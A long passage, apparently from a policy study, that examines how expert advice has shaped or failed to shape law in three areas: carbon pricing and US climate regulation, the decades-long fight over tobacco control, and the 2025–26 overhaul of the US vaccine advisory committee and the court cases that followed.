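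*Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that what members said about climate change shifted with news stories and outside events. Under the party-cue account, companies and think tanks that organised doubt about the science still bear responsibility, because they gave sceptical politicians arguments to use. The account also suggests that Democrats who keep citing the consensus may put off some of the people they most need to persuade.

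### Carbon taxes at the ballot box

Washington State's voters rejected two different carbon taxes. The economist Yoram Bauman led the campaign for the first, in 2016. It would have started at $15 a ton and returned the money, mostly by cutting the state sales tax by one percentage point. Bauman hoped to attract conservatives, but few supported it. The state Democratic Party opposed the measure, and many environmental and labour groups withheld support because it set aside no money for clean energy or poorer communities. About 59% voted no.

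Campaigners then wrote a 2018 measure for those groups that would have spent the money on clean energy, forests and local projects. Oil companies spent about $31 million opposing it, and 57% voted no. Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor studied both votes and estimated that the campaigns had reduced support to about 20 percentage points below what polls had suggested. Conservative areas preferred the 2016 version and liberal areas the 2018 one, so the redesign gained some voters and lost others.

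In 2021 Washington State's legislature passed a cap-and-trade law without asking voters. BP had spent about $13 million to defeat a carbon tax on the 2018 ballot, but it supported this law, which gave refineries free permits for their own emissions. Opponents forced a vote on repeal in 2024, after petrol prices had risen, and 62% voted to keep the law. By then the state was spending the proceeds on visible benefits, such as free public transport for young people. Voters had twice rejected a carbon price, but they may have kept this one because they didn't want to lose those benefits.

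Canada's policy came close to what the American economists recommended. From April 2019 the federal government charged for the carbon in fuel wherever a province had no comparable price. The charge rose every year, and about 90% of the money went back to households. By 2024 it was C$80 a tonne, or about 18 cents on a litre of petrol, and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year. The Parliamentary Budget Officer found that most households got back more than they paid directly, but its estimates were less favourable when it included effects on wages and investment.

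Those payments won little support for the policy. Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians before and after the charge began, and reported in 2022 that people greatly underestimated their rebates. Telling them the true amount did little to raise support. Drivers saw the price of petrol every time they filled up but received the rebate as a deposit four times a year.

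The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, promised to "axe the tax" and led the polls for well over a year. Hundreds of Canadian economists signed a letter defending carbon pricing in 2024, to little effect. In March 2025 Mark Carney, an economist and former central banker who had long supported carbon pricing, became prime minister and cut the consumer carbon charge to zero on his first day. His party won the election the following month, though Trump's threats against Canada probably mattered more to the result.

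Carney's decision to drop the consumer carbon charge looks like pandering, since he had good reason to think the policy was right, but he may have done it to save a more effective one. He kept a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters, which the Canadian Climate Institute expected to cut emissions by more than the consumer charge would. Poilievre had promised to abolish the federal industrial price too.

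### Why Europe's carbon price lasted

The European Union has priced carbon through emissions trading since 2005. The European Commission had first proposed a carbon tax, in 1992, but tax laws need the agreement of every member government, and some refused. Emissions trading counts as environmental policy, which a large majority of governments can pass even if the others object.

The EU issues a limited number of allowances each year and reduces that number annually. Power stations and factories must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A company that falls short pays a fine and still owes the missing allowances.

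For years the EU's emissions trading system looked like a failure. Governments had issued far too many allowances, nearly all of them free, so the price fell almost to zero in 2007. Power companies charged customers for allowances they had received free and made large profits. But giving out so many free allowances reduced industry's opposition, and the EU could tighten the rules later. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their allowances, and since 2019 a reserve has taken surplus allowances off the market. The price briefly reached €100 in 2023.

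By 2024 the power stations and factories in the EU Emissions Trading System were emitting about half as much as in 2005. Subsidies for wind and solar power account for part of the fall, but Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that the system itself prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, when allowances were still cheap.

Many organised interests would now lose if the EU abolished its carbon market. Governments earn money by selling allowances, and poorer member states get an extra share. Companies that have invested in cleaner plants want their competitors to keep paying. Steel and cement makers received free allowances for years, and the EU is phasing in a charge on imports as it withdraws them, much like the charge in the American economists' fourth recommendation.

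Households pay too, through their electricity bills, but few could say how much of the bill is for carbon. The EU plans a second trading system that will raise petrol and heating fuel prices more visibly. Governments have postponed its start from 2027 to 2028 and set up a fund to help poorer households with the cost. European voters may dislike carbon prices as much as Canadians do.

### Why governments choose subsidies

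Most economists consider clean energy subsidies a second-best substitute for a carbon price. Subsidies don't give people a reason to drive less, and much of the money goes to people who would have acted anyway. If the government pays $7,500 to everyone who buys an electric car, and half of them would have bought one anyway, each additional electric car costs taxpayers $15,000.

A subsidy is much easier to defend in an election than a carbon price. Leah Stokes and Mildenberger argued in a 2020 essay that a carbon price makes the costs of climate policy obvious and its benefits hard to see. With a subsidy, someone who buys an electric car notices the $7,500, while the cost is hard to see in the national budget. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), Mildenberger adds that polluting industries have allies on both sides of politics, with employers lobbying parties of the right and industrial unions lobbying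 parties of the left. A carbon price therefore meets resistance inside whichever party is in power.

Subsidies can also create new supporters for climate policy. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015) that governments should first help clean industries grow, because those industries will then lobby for stricter rules, perhaps including a carbon price. A solar company that would close without its tax credit, for example, has a strong reason to lobby. This also explains why Canada's rebates had so little political effect, since almost everyone received one but no industry depended on them.

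The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 followed this approach. It offered tax credits for electric cars, home improvements, wind and solar farms and clean-energy factories, at an expected cost of nearly $400 billion over ten years. No Republican voted for it, and the vice president broke a tie in the Senate to pass it. John Bistline and colleagues compared nine models and found that the act would bring American emissions to 43–48% below their 2005 level by 2035, up from 27–35% without it.

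Most of the new factories were planned for Republican districts, and in March 2025 a group of 21 House Republicans urged their leaders to protect the credits. In July, almost all of them voted for the budget law that cut many of those credits. The law ended the credits for electric cars within three months and those for home improvements by the end of the year. To qualify, wind and solar developers had to start building within a year or finish by the end of 2027. Nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture kept most of their support.

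Three years was probably too short for the new industries to become powerful. Stokes had warned in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020) that passing a law doesn't guarantee victory for supporters of clean energy, because established companies keep fighting it. She describes how electric utilities got American states to weaken their renewable energy laws years after passing them. The 2025 cuts fit her account well. They also show that party loyalty can outweigh local jobs, at least when the president wants a bill badly.

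### The EPA withdraws its finding

Congress passed no climate law for most of this period, so presidents relied on the Clean Air Act of 1970. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under that act. The EPA then had to decide whether they endanger people, and in 2009 it found that they do. It used this "endangerment finding" as the basis for limits on emissions from cars and trucks. Congress had delegated the decision to an agency with plenty of scientific expertise, but the president chooses the agency's head.

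On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the 2009 endangerment finding and all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The agency claims the repeal will save more than $1.3 trillion (Oil & Gas Journal, *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules*, 2026).

The EPA at first disputed the science. Its 2025 proposal drew on a report by five sceptical researchers the Energy Department had picked. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine replied that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute", and in the final rule the agency said it was no longer relying on the report. The scientists had more or less won the argument about facts, but the EPA went ahead with the policy on other grounds. It argued that Congress had never clearly given it power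 over so large a question, and that limiting emissions from American vehicles would be futile because it would barely affect the climate.

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued within a week. In March, 24 states, 10 cities and five counties filed their own challenge, by Jones Day's count. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join the case on the EPA's side. The states divided largely by party, according to Bloomberg Government's *Endangerment Finding's Repeal Divides Blue, Red States Again* (2026). The challengers also complain that the public had no chance to comment on the modelling behind the futility argument.

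On 5 October the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the repeal while it considers the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). It also refused to pause the case so that the EPA could reconsider. In late November the case was still pending and the repeal was in force.

On 14 September the EPA also repealed its 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to scrap all the remaining ones, and opponents have challenged that repeal too, according to Jones (2026) in *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*.

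Lawyers expect the vehicle case to reach the Supreme Court, where none of the five justices in the 2007 majority still sits. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer quoted in Bracewell (2026), thinks winning in the appeals court could in some ways be the "worst possible outcome" for the administration, which wants the Supreme Court to hear the case. If the justices never heard it, a later president could try to restore the finding. If they ruled that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, no president could regulate them under that act unless Congress passed a new law.

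## Tobacco control

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Both countries took about half a century to adopt most of what doctors had asked for. Congress did not give a federal agency broad authority over cigarettes until 2009. Smoking has killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964, according to a government estimate cited in Virginia Tech (2016).

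| Year | Event | US adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Studies link smoking to lung cancer | |
| 1954 | Tobacco companies publish their "Frank Statement" | |
| 1964 | Surgeon General's report | 42.4% (1965) |
| 1971 | Ban on broadcast advertising takes effect | 37.4% (1970) |
| 1998 | Companies settle with the states | 24.1% |
| 2009 | Congress gives the Food and Drug Administration authority | 20.6% |
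| 2025 | Latest figure | 9.1% |

The latest figure comes from Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo (2026), in *Early Release of Selected Estimates*. In Britain, 80% of men smoked in 1950 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). By 2025, 9.8% of all UK adults smoked (Clearing the Air, *UK smoking falls below one in 10*).

### How doctors came to agree

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients, mostly in London hospitals, with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other illnesses. Nearly every man smoked and most smokers never got lung cancer, so people could hardly have noticed the danger in daily life.

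Other scientists took time to accept the finding. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who ruled against the tobacco companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), found that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964. That year a committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's leading public health official, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In the seven studies that had followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer nearly 11 times as often as non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee dismissed two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. Those studies compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not record which workers smoked.

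British doctors were slow to give advice on smoking. *Medicine and the Public* (Berridge, 2007) describes how the president of the Royal College of Physicians refused to issue a statement in 1956 because he doubted that advising the public was the college's job. His successor disagreed, and in 1962 the college published a report that suggested seven measures: public education, limits on sales to children, limits on advertising, higher taxes, information about tar and nicotine, limits on smoking in public places, and clinics for people who wanted to quit. Governments have since used all seven, so they did not lack policy ideas in the decades after the report.

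### How the industry kept the question open

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met to plan a response to the research, and they jointly hired a public relations firm. The companies agreed not to advertise their own brands as less likely to cause "you-know-what". In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer and that more research was needed. They held this "open question" position for over forty years, while acknowledging internally that smoking causes disease. The D.C. Circuit summarised the evidence when it reviewed Kessler's judgment in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009).

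The companies paid for research through a joint council. Some of it was ordinary science, but the council also funded "special projects" to produce favourable results and witnesses for court cases. Company lawyers told scientists which studies to do and checked their papers before publication, according to the judgment's introduction, reprinted in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006). The companies only needed enough studies for someone to be able to say that the safety of cigarettes was still an open question.

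Tobacco companies also demanded a kind of proof that nobody could supply. They argued that a statistical link was not conclusive because smokers might differ from non-smokers in some other way. Ruling that out completely would require making randomly chosen people smoke for decades. A company can also always say that more research is needed, because scientists can always learn more about how a disease develops.

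News organisations helped the tobacco industry by giving the two sides equal standing. When the Royal College published its report, the BBC's main current affairs programme put its president opposite the chairman of the manufacturers' committee. Viewers saw two men disagreeing, although the president spoke for a committee that had spent over two years reviewing the evidence. An executive at Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo describing the industry's strategy.

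The companies also understood their product better than outside experts did. They knew that people who switched to low-tar cigarettes inhaled more deeply or smoked more of them, and so got little or no benefit. Regulators, who measured tar with smoking machines, took much longer to realise this.

Kessler ruled that all this amounted to a racketeering conspiracy to deceive the public. It was a civil case, so the government had to show only that its claims were more likely true than not. It failed to prove that the companies had deliberately held back safer cigarettes, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports. But the trial lasted nine months, with almost 14,000 exhibits, and the appeals court upheld most of the judgment. A tobacco campaigner quoted by Virginia Tech says other industries later used the same methods, including on climate change.

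### Why governments waited even when they believed the doctors

Organised doubt explains less of the delay in Britain, where the government fully accepted Doll and Hill's conclusions in 1957. After the 1962 report, Lord Hailsham, who chaired the cabinet committee on smoking, told manufacturers that the government accepted the scientific case but that it was "not the government's purpose to induce any catastrophic change in smoking habits". Surveys suggested that most of the public already knew about the link with lung cancer.

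Berridge shows that ministers had other reasons to hesitate. Tobacco taxes raised a lot of revenue, many voters smoked, and politicians doubted that they should tell adults to give up a legal habit. Officials feared that higher taxes would penalise the poor. Ministers chose health education and voluntary limits on advertising, and met the manufacturers only after making their main decisions. They decided not to make a public statement, so they did not meet Collins and Evans's condition of overruling experts openly. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965 and put warnings on packets in 1971.

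In 1964, the United States Federal Trade Commission planned to require cigarette packets and advertisements to carry a warning that smoking could cause death. Congress passed a weaker law instead. It required packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from 1966, but for several years it barred the commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements. The law also gave tobacco companies the defence in court that they had warned their customers.

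The next law, in 1970, strengthened the warning on packets, banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, and stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. The broadcast ban may have helped the industry by removing most of the free anti-smoking messages from the air. Since 1967, broadcasters who ran cigarette advertisements had also had to give free time to these messages, and cigarette sales per adult had fallen. After the ban, sales per adult rose again for a few years.

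### Non-smokers and local laws

Smokers could say that the risk was their own business until other people complained about the smoke. The early complaints were more about unpleasant smoke than about cancer. British officials noticed in 1962 that the public thought of smoking more as a nuisance than as a risk. Because many people disliked smoke, early restrictions came before the scientific consensus on secondhand smoke. Minnesota required non-smoking areas in most public places in 1975, and Berkeley, California, restricted smoking in restaurants in 1977. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had about twice the usual risk of lung cancer, and in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes the disease.

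The tobacco companies' documents show that they thought public perception of secondhand smoke could determine whether the industry survived. They set up a Center for Indoor Air Research to fund studies that would look independent. The campaign group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights quotes Kessler's finding that the companies privately recognised the danger to non-smokers.

City councils were harder for the tobacco industry to control than Congress, where a few well-placed members from tobacco states could block a bill. Companies could not easily send lobbyists to hundreds of council meetings. Each local law also gave other cities some evidence of its effects. Studies of sales tax records mostly found that restaurants did not lose customers, although their owners had predicted that they would.

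The industry responded by asking state legislatures for weak laws that would stop cities from passing stronger ones, and more than a dozen states passed them. In California, Philip Morris backed a 1994 ballot measure that would have replaced local rules with a looser statewide law, and about 71% of voters rejected it. California had already passed a workplace smoking ban, which it extended to bars in 1998. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces nationwide in 2004 and England followed in 2007, but the United States still has no general federal ban.

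The minimum age for buying tobacco spread the same way. Needham, a town in Massachusetts, raised it to 21 in 2005. Hundreds of other places copied Needham, and Congress made 21 the national minimum in December 2019.

### Lawsuits and the companies' documents

For forty years tobacco companies defeated almost every smoker who sued them. They argued in court that smokers had known the risks and accepted them, while telling the public that the risks were unproven. In 1994 Mississippi sued the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers who relied on public health insurance. The companies' usual defence worked less well because the state itself had not accepted the risks of smoking, and other states soon filed their own suits.

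The same year, a former paralegal leaked thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents. Minnesota's lawsuit then forced the companies to hand over millions more. One manufacturer, Liggett, broke with the others, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and cooperated with the states.

In 1998 the largest tobacco companies reached a settlement with 46 states. Under this settlement and separate deals with the other four states, they agreed to pay about $246 billion over 25 years. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* attributes that total to the 46-state settlement alone. The companies also had to stop advertising on billboards, close their joint research council and lobbying institute, and put their documents online.

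The federal racketeering suit, which began in 1999, had fewer direct results. The appeals court ruled that the government could not take the companies' past profits, and Kessler could not make them pay for a national programme to help smokers quit under the same reasoning. She ordered them to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the first ones until November 2017. Philip Morris USA (2010) complained to the Supreme Court that the government had used the lawsuit to seek powers over the industry that it had been "unable to secure through the legislative process".

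The complaint had some basis. In 1998 a bill to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco failed in the Senate, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no such authority under existing law. Congress granted that authority in June 2009 but forbade the agency to ban all cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, and its rivals suspected that the limits on advertising would protect its position. The ozone treaty had similarly favoured companies with large laboratories. The tobacco companies then argued that the new law made Kessler's orders unnecessary, but the courts disagreed, according to Courthouse News.

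### What ended the delay

More than half of the fall in American smoking since 1965 came before the 1998 settlement. The fall sped up afterwards, from about 1.7% to about 3.5% of remaining smokers a year. But over the same period taxes rose, indoor bans spread and many smokers switched to e-cigarettes, so we can't attribute all of the speed-up to the settlement.

Of all the causes of lower smoking, higher prices have the strongest evidence. In rich countries, a 10% rise in price typically cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%. The federal tax stayed at eight cents a pack from 1951 until 1983, while inflation eroded nearly three-quarters of its value. Congress raised it to $1.01 in 2009 and used the increase to pay for children's health insurance. The settlement also worked partly as a tax, because the companies almost immediately raised their prices by about a fifth to pay for it.

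A country could reduce smoking without large lawsuits. About 45% of British adults smoked in 1974, compared with 37% of Americans. The two rates are now nearly the same, although British courts never imposed anything like the American settlement. The documents that American lawyers obtained may still have helped, because campaigners everywhere could read them.

The industry's loss of credibility is hard to separate from the lawsuits that caused much of it. The best evidence that the loss mattered comes from an American advertising campaign that told teenagers how the companies had manipulated people. The campaign began with settlement money. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared areas with more and less exposure to the advertisements, and estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking from 1999 to 2002.

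Local action to protect non-smokers seems most likely to have broken the political deadlock. It began about twenty years before the companies' documents came out, it succeeded while Congress was still protecting the industry, and the companies saw secondhand smoke as a threat to their survival. Lawsuits then forced national companies to hand over money and documents, which local councils could not do. Engstrom and Rabin caution against treating such suits as a model for other problems, and in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (2021) they stress how much tobacco differs from opioids, the subject of a later wave of litigation.

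There is less evidence that the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty made much difference. It commits members to require health warnings, limit advertising, protect people from smoke and keep the industry out of health policy. More than 180 countries and other parties have joined, but the United States signed the treaty and never ratified it. Steven Hoffman and colleagues found in 2019 that global cigarette consumption had not fallen any faster after the treaty than before. Unlike the ozone treaty, the tobacco treaty has no trade restrictions to make members comply.

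### Banning sales to a generation

A generational ban makes it permanently illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born after a certain date. New Zealand passed one in 2022, for people born from 2009 onwards, along with deep cuts to nicotine levels and the number of shops selling cigarettes. A new coalition government repealed the law in February 2024, before those measures took effect. Ministers warned of a black market, but the finance minister had also said that the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. Although tobacco taxes discourage smoking, the revenue also gives governments a financial reason to let tobacco sales continue.

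The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*. A Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed the ban and a Labour government passed it, which may make it less likely to be repealed than New Zealand's was. Anyone who can legally buy cigarettes today can also continue to do so, so existing smokers have little reason to oppose the ban.

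## Vaccine policy in the United States

Doctors spent decades trying to get their advice on tobacco into law, but their advice on vaccines already had legal force through a committee whose recommendations American governments had followed for about sixty years. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all of the committee's members without needing a new law.

### How the committee's votes took effect

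The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), founded in 1964, advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Choosing new members used to take about two years. Small working groups studied the research on a vaccine and drafted a recommendation, considering how much harm the disease does, how safe and effective the vaccine is, what it costs and whether clinics could deliver it. The full committee then voted in public, and the CDC's director decided whether to adopt its recommendation. Directors nearly always did, but in 2021 the director recommended COVID-19 boosters for people in high-risk jobs after the committee had voted against them.

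The committee also voted each year on the schedules that tell doctors which vaccines to give at which age (Congressional Research Service, *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*). These schedules are formally only advice, but Congress tied several programmes to them. The federal court ruling *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026) lists the main ones. Private insurers must cover the vaccines ACIP recommends at no cost to patients. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, must cover them too, and some veterans' benefits follow the adult schedule. The federal government also buys vaccines from a list that ACIP sets and gives them to clinics through the Vaccines for Children programme, which serves about half of American children.

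States decide which vaccines children need for school, but many of their laws refer to ACIP or the CDC. In some states, pharmacists could give a vaccine without a prescription only if ACIP had recommended it.

### Why few people objected

The evidence for the main childhood vaccines is very strong. CDC researchers estimated in 2024 that routine vaccination had prevented about 1.1 million deaths among Americans born between 1994 and 2023. Both parties helped build the vaccination system. Ronald Reagan signed a 1986 law that set up a fund for people injured by vaccines and protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. Bill Clinton signed the law creating Vaccines for Children in 1993, after a measles epidemic killed more than 100 people.

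Nobody with much political power stood to lose. Taxpayers and people with insurance shared the cost, and manufacturers wanted ACIP to recommend their products. Parents who objected could usually opt out, which gave them less reason to campaign against the whole system. All states require vaccines for school and allow medical exemptions, and most also allow religious or philosophical ones, according to Vaccinate Your Family's *National Kindergarten Vaccination Coverage Rate Data Continues to Show Declines in Protection*.

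ACIP could also reverse its recommendations. In 1998 it recommended RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Doctors then reported that some vaccinated babies had developed a dangerous bowel blockage, and the committee withdrew its recommendation in 1999. Defend Public Health (2026) cites the episode in a court brief supporting the old system.

Experts agree less about how many vaccines a country should recommend for every child. Denmark recommends fewer than the United States did, partly because its public health system reliably finds the pregnant women and children at highest risk. A government can therefore question part of the schedule without denying that vaccines work.

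### What COVID-19 did to trust in scientists

In April 2020, 85% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. By late 2023, those shares had fallen to 61% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats. Confidence among Republicans recovered only slightly the next year, to 66%.

Health officials had given their critics some good arguments. Scientists should change their advice when they learn more, but officials had often sounded surer than the evidence allowed. In February 2020 the Surgeon General told people to stop buying masks because they did not protect the general public, and in April the CDC recommended face coverings for everyone. For months the CDC advised schools to keep pupils six feet apart, which many schools could do only by having some pupils learn from home. In March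 2021 it cut the distance to three feet. Officials also suggested that vaccinated people would rarely spread the virus, which soon proved wrong once the Delta variant arrived.

School closures did more lasting harm. Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues found in 2022 that pupils in high-poverty schools that had taught remotely for most of the previous school year had lost about half a year's normal progress in maths. Epidemiologists could estimate how much a closure would slow the virus, but their expertise could not tell them how to weigh that against a child's education. Politicians who said they were simply following the science hid the fact that they were making that choice.

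These mistakes don't fully explain the gap between the parties. Democrats heard the same changing advice, and schools in Democratic areas generally stayed closed longer, yet Democrats' confidence fell much less. Messages from party leaders probably account for much of the difference, since Republicans attacked federal health officials while Democrats defended them. The distrust also spread to older vaccines. In 2019, 79% of Republicans told Pew that healthy children should have to be vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella to attend public school. By 2023, 57% said so, while support among Democrats had barely changed.

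### How Kennedy replaced the committee

Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for about twenty years before the Senate confirmed him as health secretary by 52 votes to 48 on 13 February 2025. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor whose support Kennedy needed, told the Senate that Kennedy had promised to maintain ACIP without changes.

On 27 May Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women, without consulting its vaccine advisory committee, ACIP. Experts disagreed on the subject, and some European countries had already stopped offering the vaccine to most healthy children. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, saying it would no longer be "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", as California Insider quotes him. He named the first replacements two days later.

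The charge that ACIP served the drug companies was out of date. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in August 2025 that about 43% of ACIP members had declared a conflict of interest in 2000, and 5% in 2024. The charge was still politically useful because it let Kennedy present defiance of the experts as independence from a rich industry.

The new committee voted in June against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it voted to make COVID-19 vaccination a decision between patients and their doctors, and in December it voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. The CDC adopted all three changes. Kennedy had meanwhile forced out the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, who testified that he had told her to approve the committee's recommendations in advance.

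President Trump then asked health officials to bring the childhood schedule closer to those of other rich countries. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11. It still recommended the measles vaccine for every child, but no longer those against flu, rotavirus and hepatitis A, among others. This time the administration did not consult the committee that Kennedy had chosen.

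Kennedy probably believes what he says about vaccines, just as Trump probably believes in tariffs. Trump gained politically from Kennedy's endorsement in the 2024 election and from the support of Kennedy's followers, whom pollsters could easily miss because they were few but committed. The changes to vaccine policy may have been a political liability. According to Newsday, the White House had appeared to be shifting its focus from vaccines to healthy food before the November 2026 midterm elections.

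### The courts restore the old schedule

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 ACIP members and every vote the new committee had taken. Murphy found that the CDC could not bypass ACIP when Congress had tied so many benefits to the committee's recommendations. He also found that Kennedy had probably broken a law requiring advisory committees to be fairly balanced, noting that even on "the most generous reading" only six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines.

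The government's lawyers had argued that the schedule was only advice and that courts had no power to review it. When Murphy asked whether a court could intervene if the secretary told people to get a shot that gave them measles, one of them said no.

The ruling is preliminary, and the administration appealed only against the suspension of Kennedy's appointees. In their June *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At a hearing on 6 October, some appeals judges seemed to doubt that Murphy had explained why he could block the appointments (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Trump had also signed an order directing the CDC to align with the assessment behind the shorter schedule (CBS News, *Trump signs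 order directing CDC to align with assessment*). But in mid-November the cuts to the schedule were still on hold (Shalev, 2026, *Kennedy Cut Six Vaccines; Six Diseases May Follow Measles*).

Murphy could restore the old recommendations but did not reinstate the experts. By the October hearing, ACIP had not met since his ruling and had cancelled two meetings. Stobbe (2026) reports in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the Food and Drug Administration had approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, but federal recommendations had stopped. Salon (2026) reports that the CDC merely extended its 2025 flu advice for another year.

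### What states, doctors and insurers did

Doctors' organisations fairly quickly replaced the committee's advice with their own. The American Academy of Pediatrics published a childhood schedule in August 2025, and groups representing family doctors and obstetricians also issued recommendations. Kennedy responded the same day by warning doctors that the 1986 law would not protect them from lawsuits if their advice differed from the CDC's. Many continued to give different advice. By August 2026, according to *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026), some paediatricians and health departments were writing their own guidance for families because they no longer trusted the CDC's.

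States split largely along party lines. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and several northeastern states formed another. California also changed its law to require insurers to cover the vaccines its health department recommended. Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end all school vaccine requirements. Healthbeat's *Kennedy's take on vaccine science fractures cohesive national public health strategies* (2025) describes this as the break-up of a national policy that had lasted three decades. California, Pennsylvania, Oregon and other states later sued over the January schedule, according to CIDRAP's *The State of U.S. Vaccine Policy*.

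States can't fully replace the federal rules. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills directly instead of buying insurance, and federal law preempts state rules on what those plans must cover. The main insurers' association helped fill this gap with a voluntary promise that its members would keep covering the shots through the end of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That promise is about to expire. While Murphy's order stands, the law still requires insurers to cover the vaccines on the old schedule, but not a new vaccine that ACIP has never considered.

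Nobody has found a good substitute for ACIP's role in buying vaccines for poorer children. Medical societies can publish their own schedules, but they can't make the federal government buy the vaccines. In October 2025, Vaccines for Children couldn't ship the updated COVID-19 vaccine to clinics until the CDC approved the new committee's votes, according to Axios' *CDC formally approves RFK Jr. vaccine panel recommendations* (2025). Doctors who distrusted Kennedy's committee still needed its votes to get vaccines through the program.

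### Vaccination rates and measles

Fewer children have started school fully vaccinated since the pandemic. In the 2019–20 school year, 95.2% of kindergartners had received their measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but only 92.4% had in 2025–26, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026). All but 11 states are now below the 95% coverage that generally prevents measles from spreading. The share of kindergartners with an exemption rose in a single year from 3.6% to a record 4.2%, or about 155,000 children. Medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so religious and personal exemptions account for the whole rise.

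The United States recorded 285 measles cases in 2024 and more than 2,200 in 2025, when three people died. HealthDay (2026) reports that cases in 2026 had passed the 2025 total by 18 August. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls this the worst resurgence in 35 years.

Not all of this can be attributed to Kennedy. Vaccination rates had been falling for years before he took office, and most children who started kindergarten in autumn 2025 had been due their first measles dose around 2021. The large outbreak in West Texas began in January 2025, before the Senate confirmed him. Canada, with a very different government, had more than 5,000 measles cases in 2025 and lost its official measles elimination status. Kennedy's statements may still have persuaded some parents to refuse vaccines, but the national figures can't show how many. Most parents who have begun to distrust vaccines since 2025 will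 not affect the kindergarten figures for several years.

### Who appoints the experts

Congress wrote ACIP into at least four laws but left the health secretary free to choose and dismiss its members. Maskin and Tirole argue for giving technical decisions to people who don't face voters, assuming that those people can then act on what they know. ACIP's members could do so only while the secretary allowed it, so delegation did not protect their judgement from a politician who had promised to overturn it. Earlier secretaries of both parties had left the committee alone, apparently because they wanted its advice or saw nothing to gain by interfering.

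Tying so many programmes to one committee also meant that Kennedy could affect insurance, federal purchasing and pharmacies across the country at once by replacing 17 people. Congress had likewise delegated tariff powers to presidents who favoured freer trade, and those powers proved just as useful to a president who did not. Government bodies that test AI models could have the same weakness if the officials who appoint their staff stop wanting honest results.

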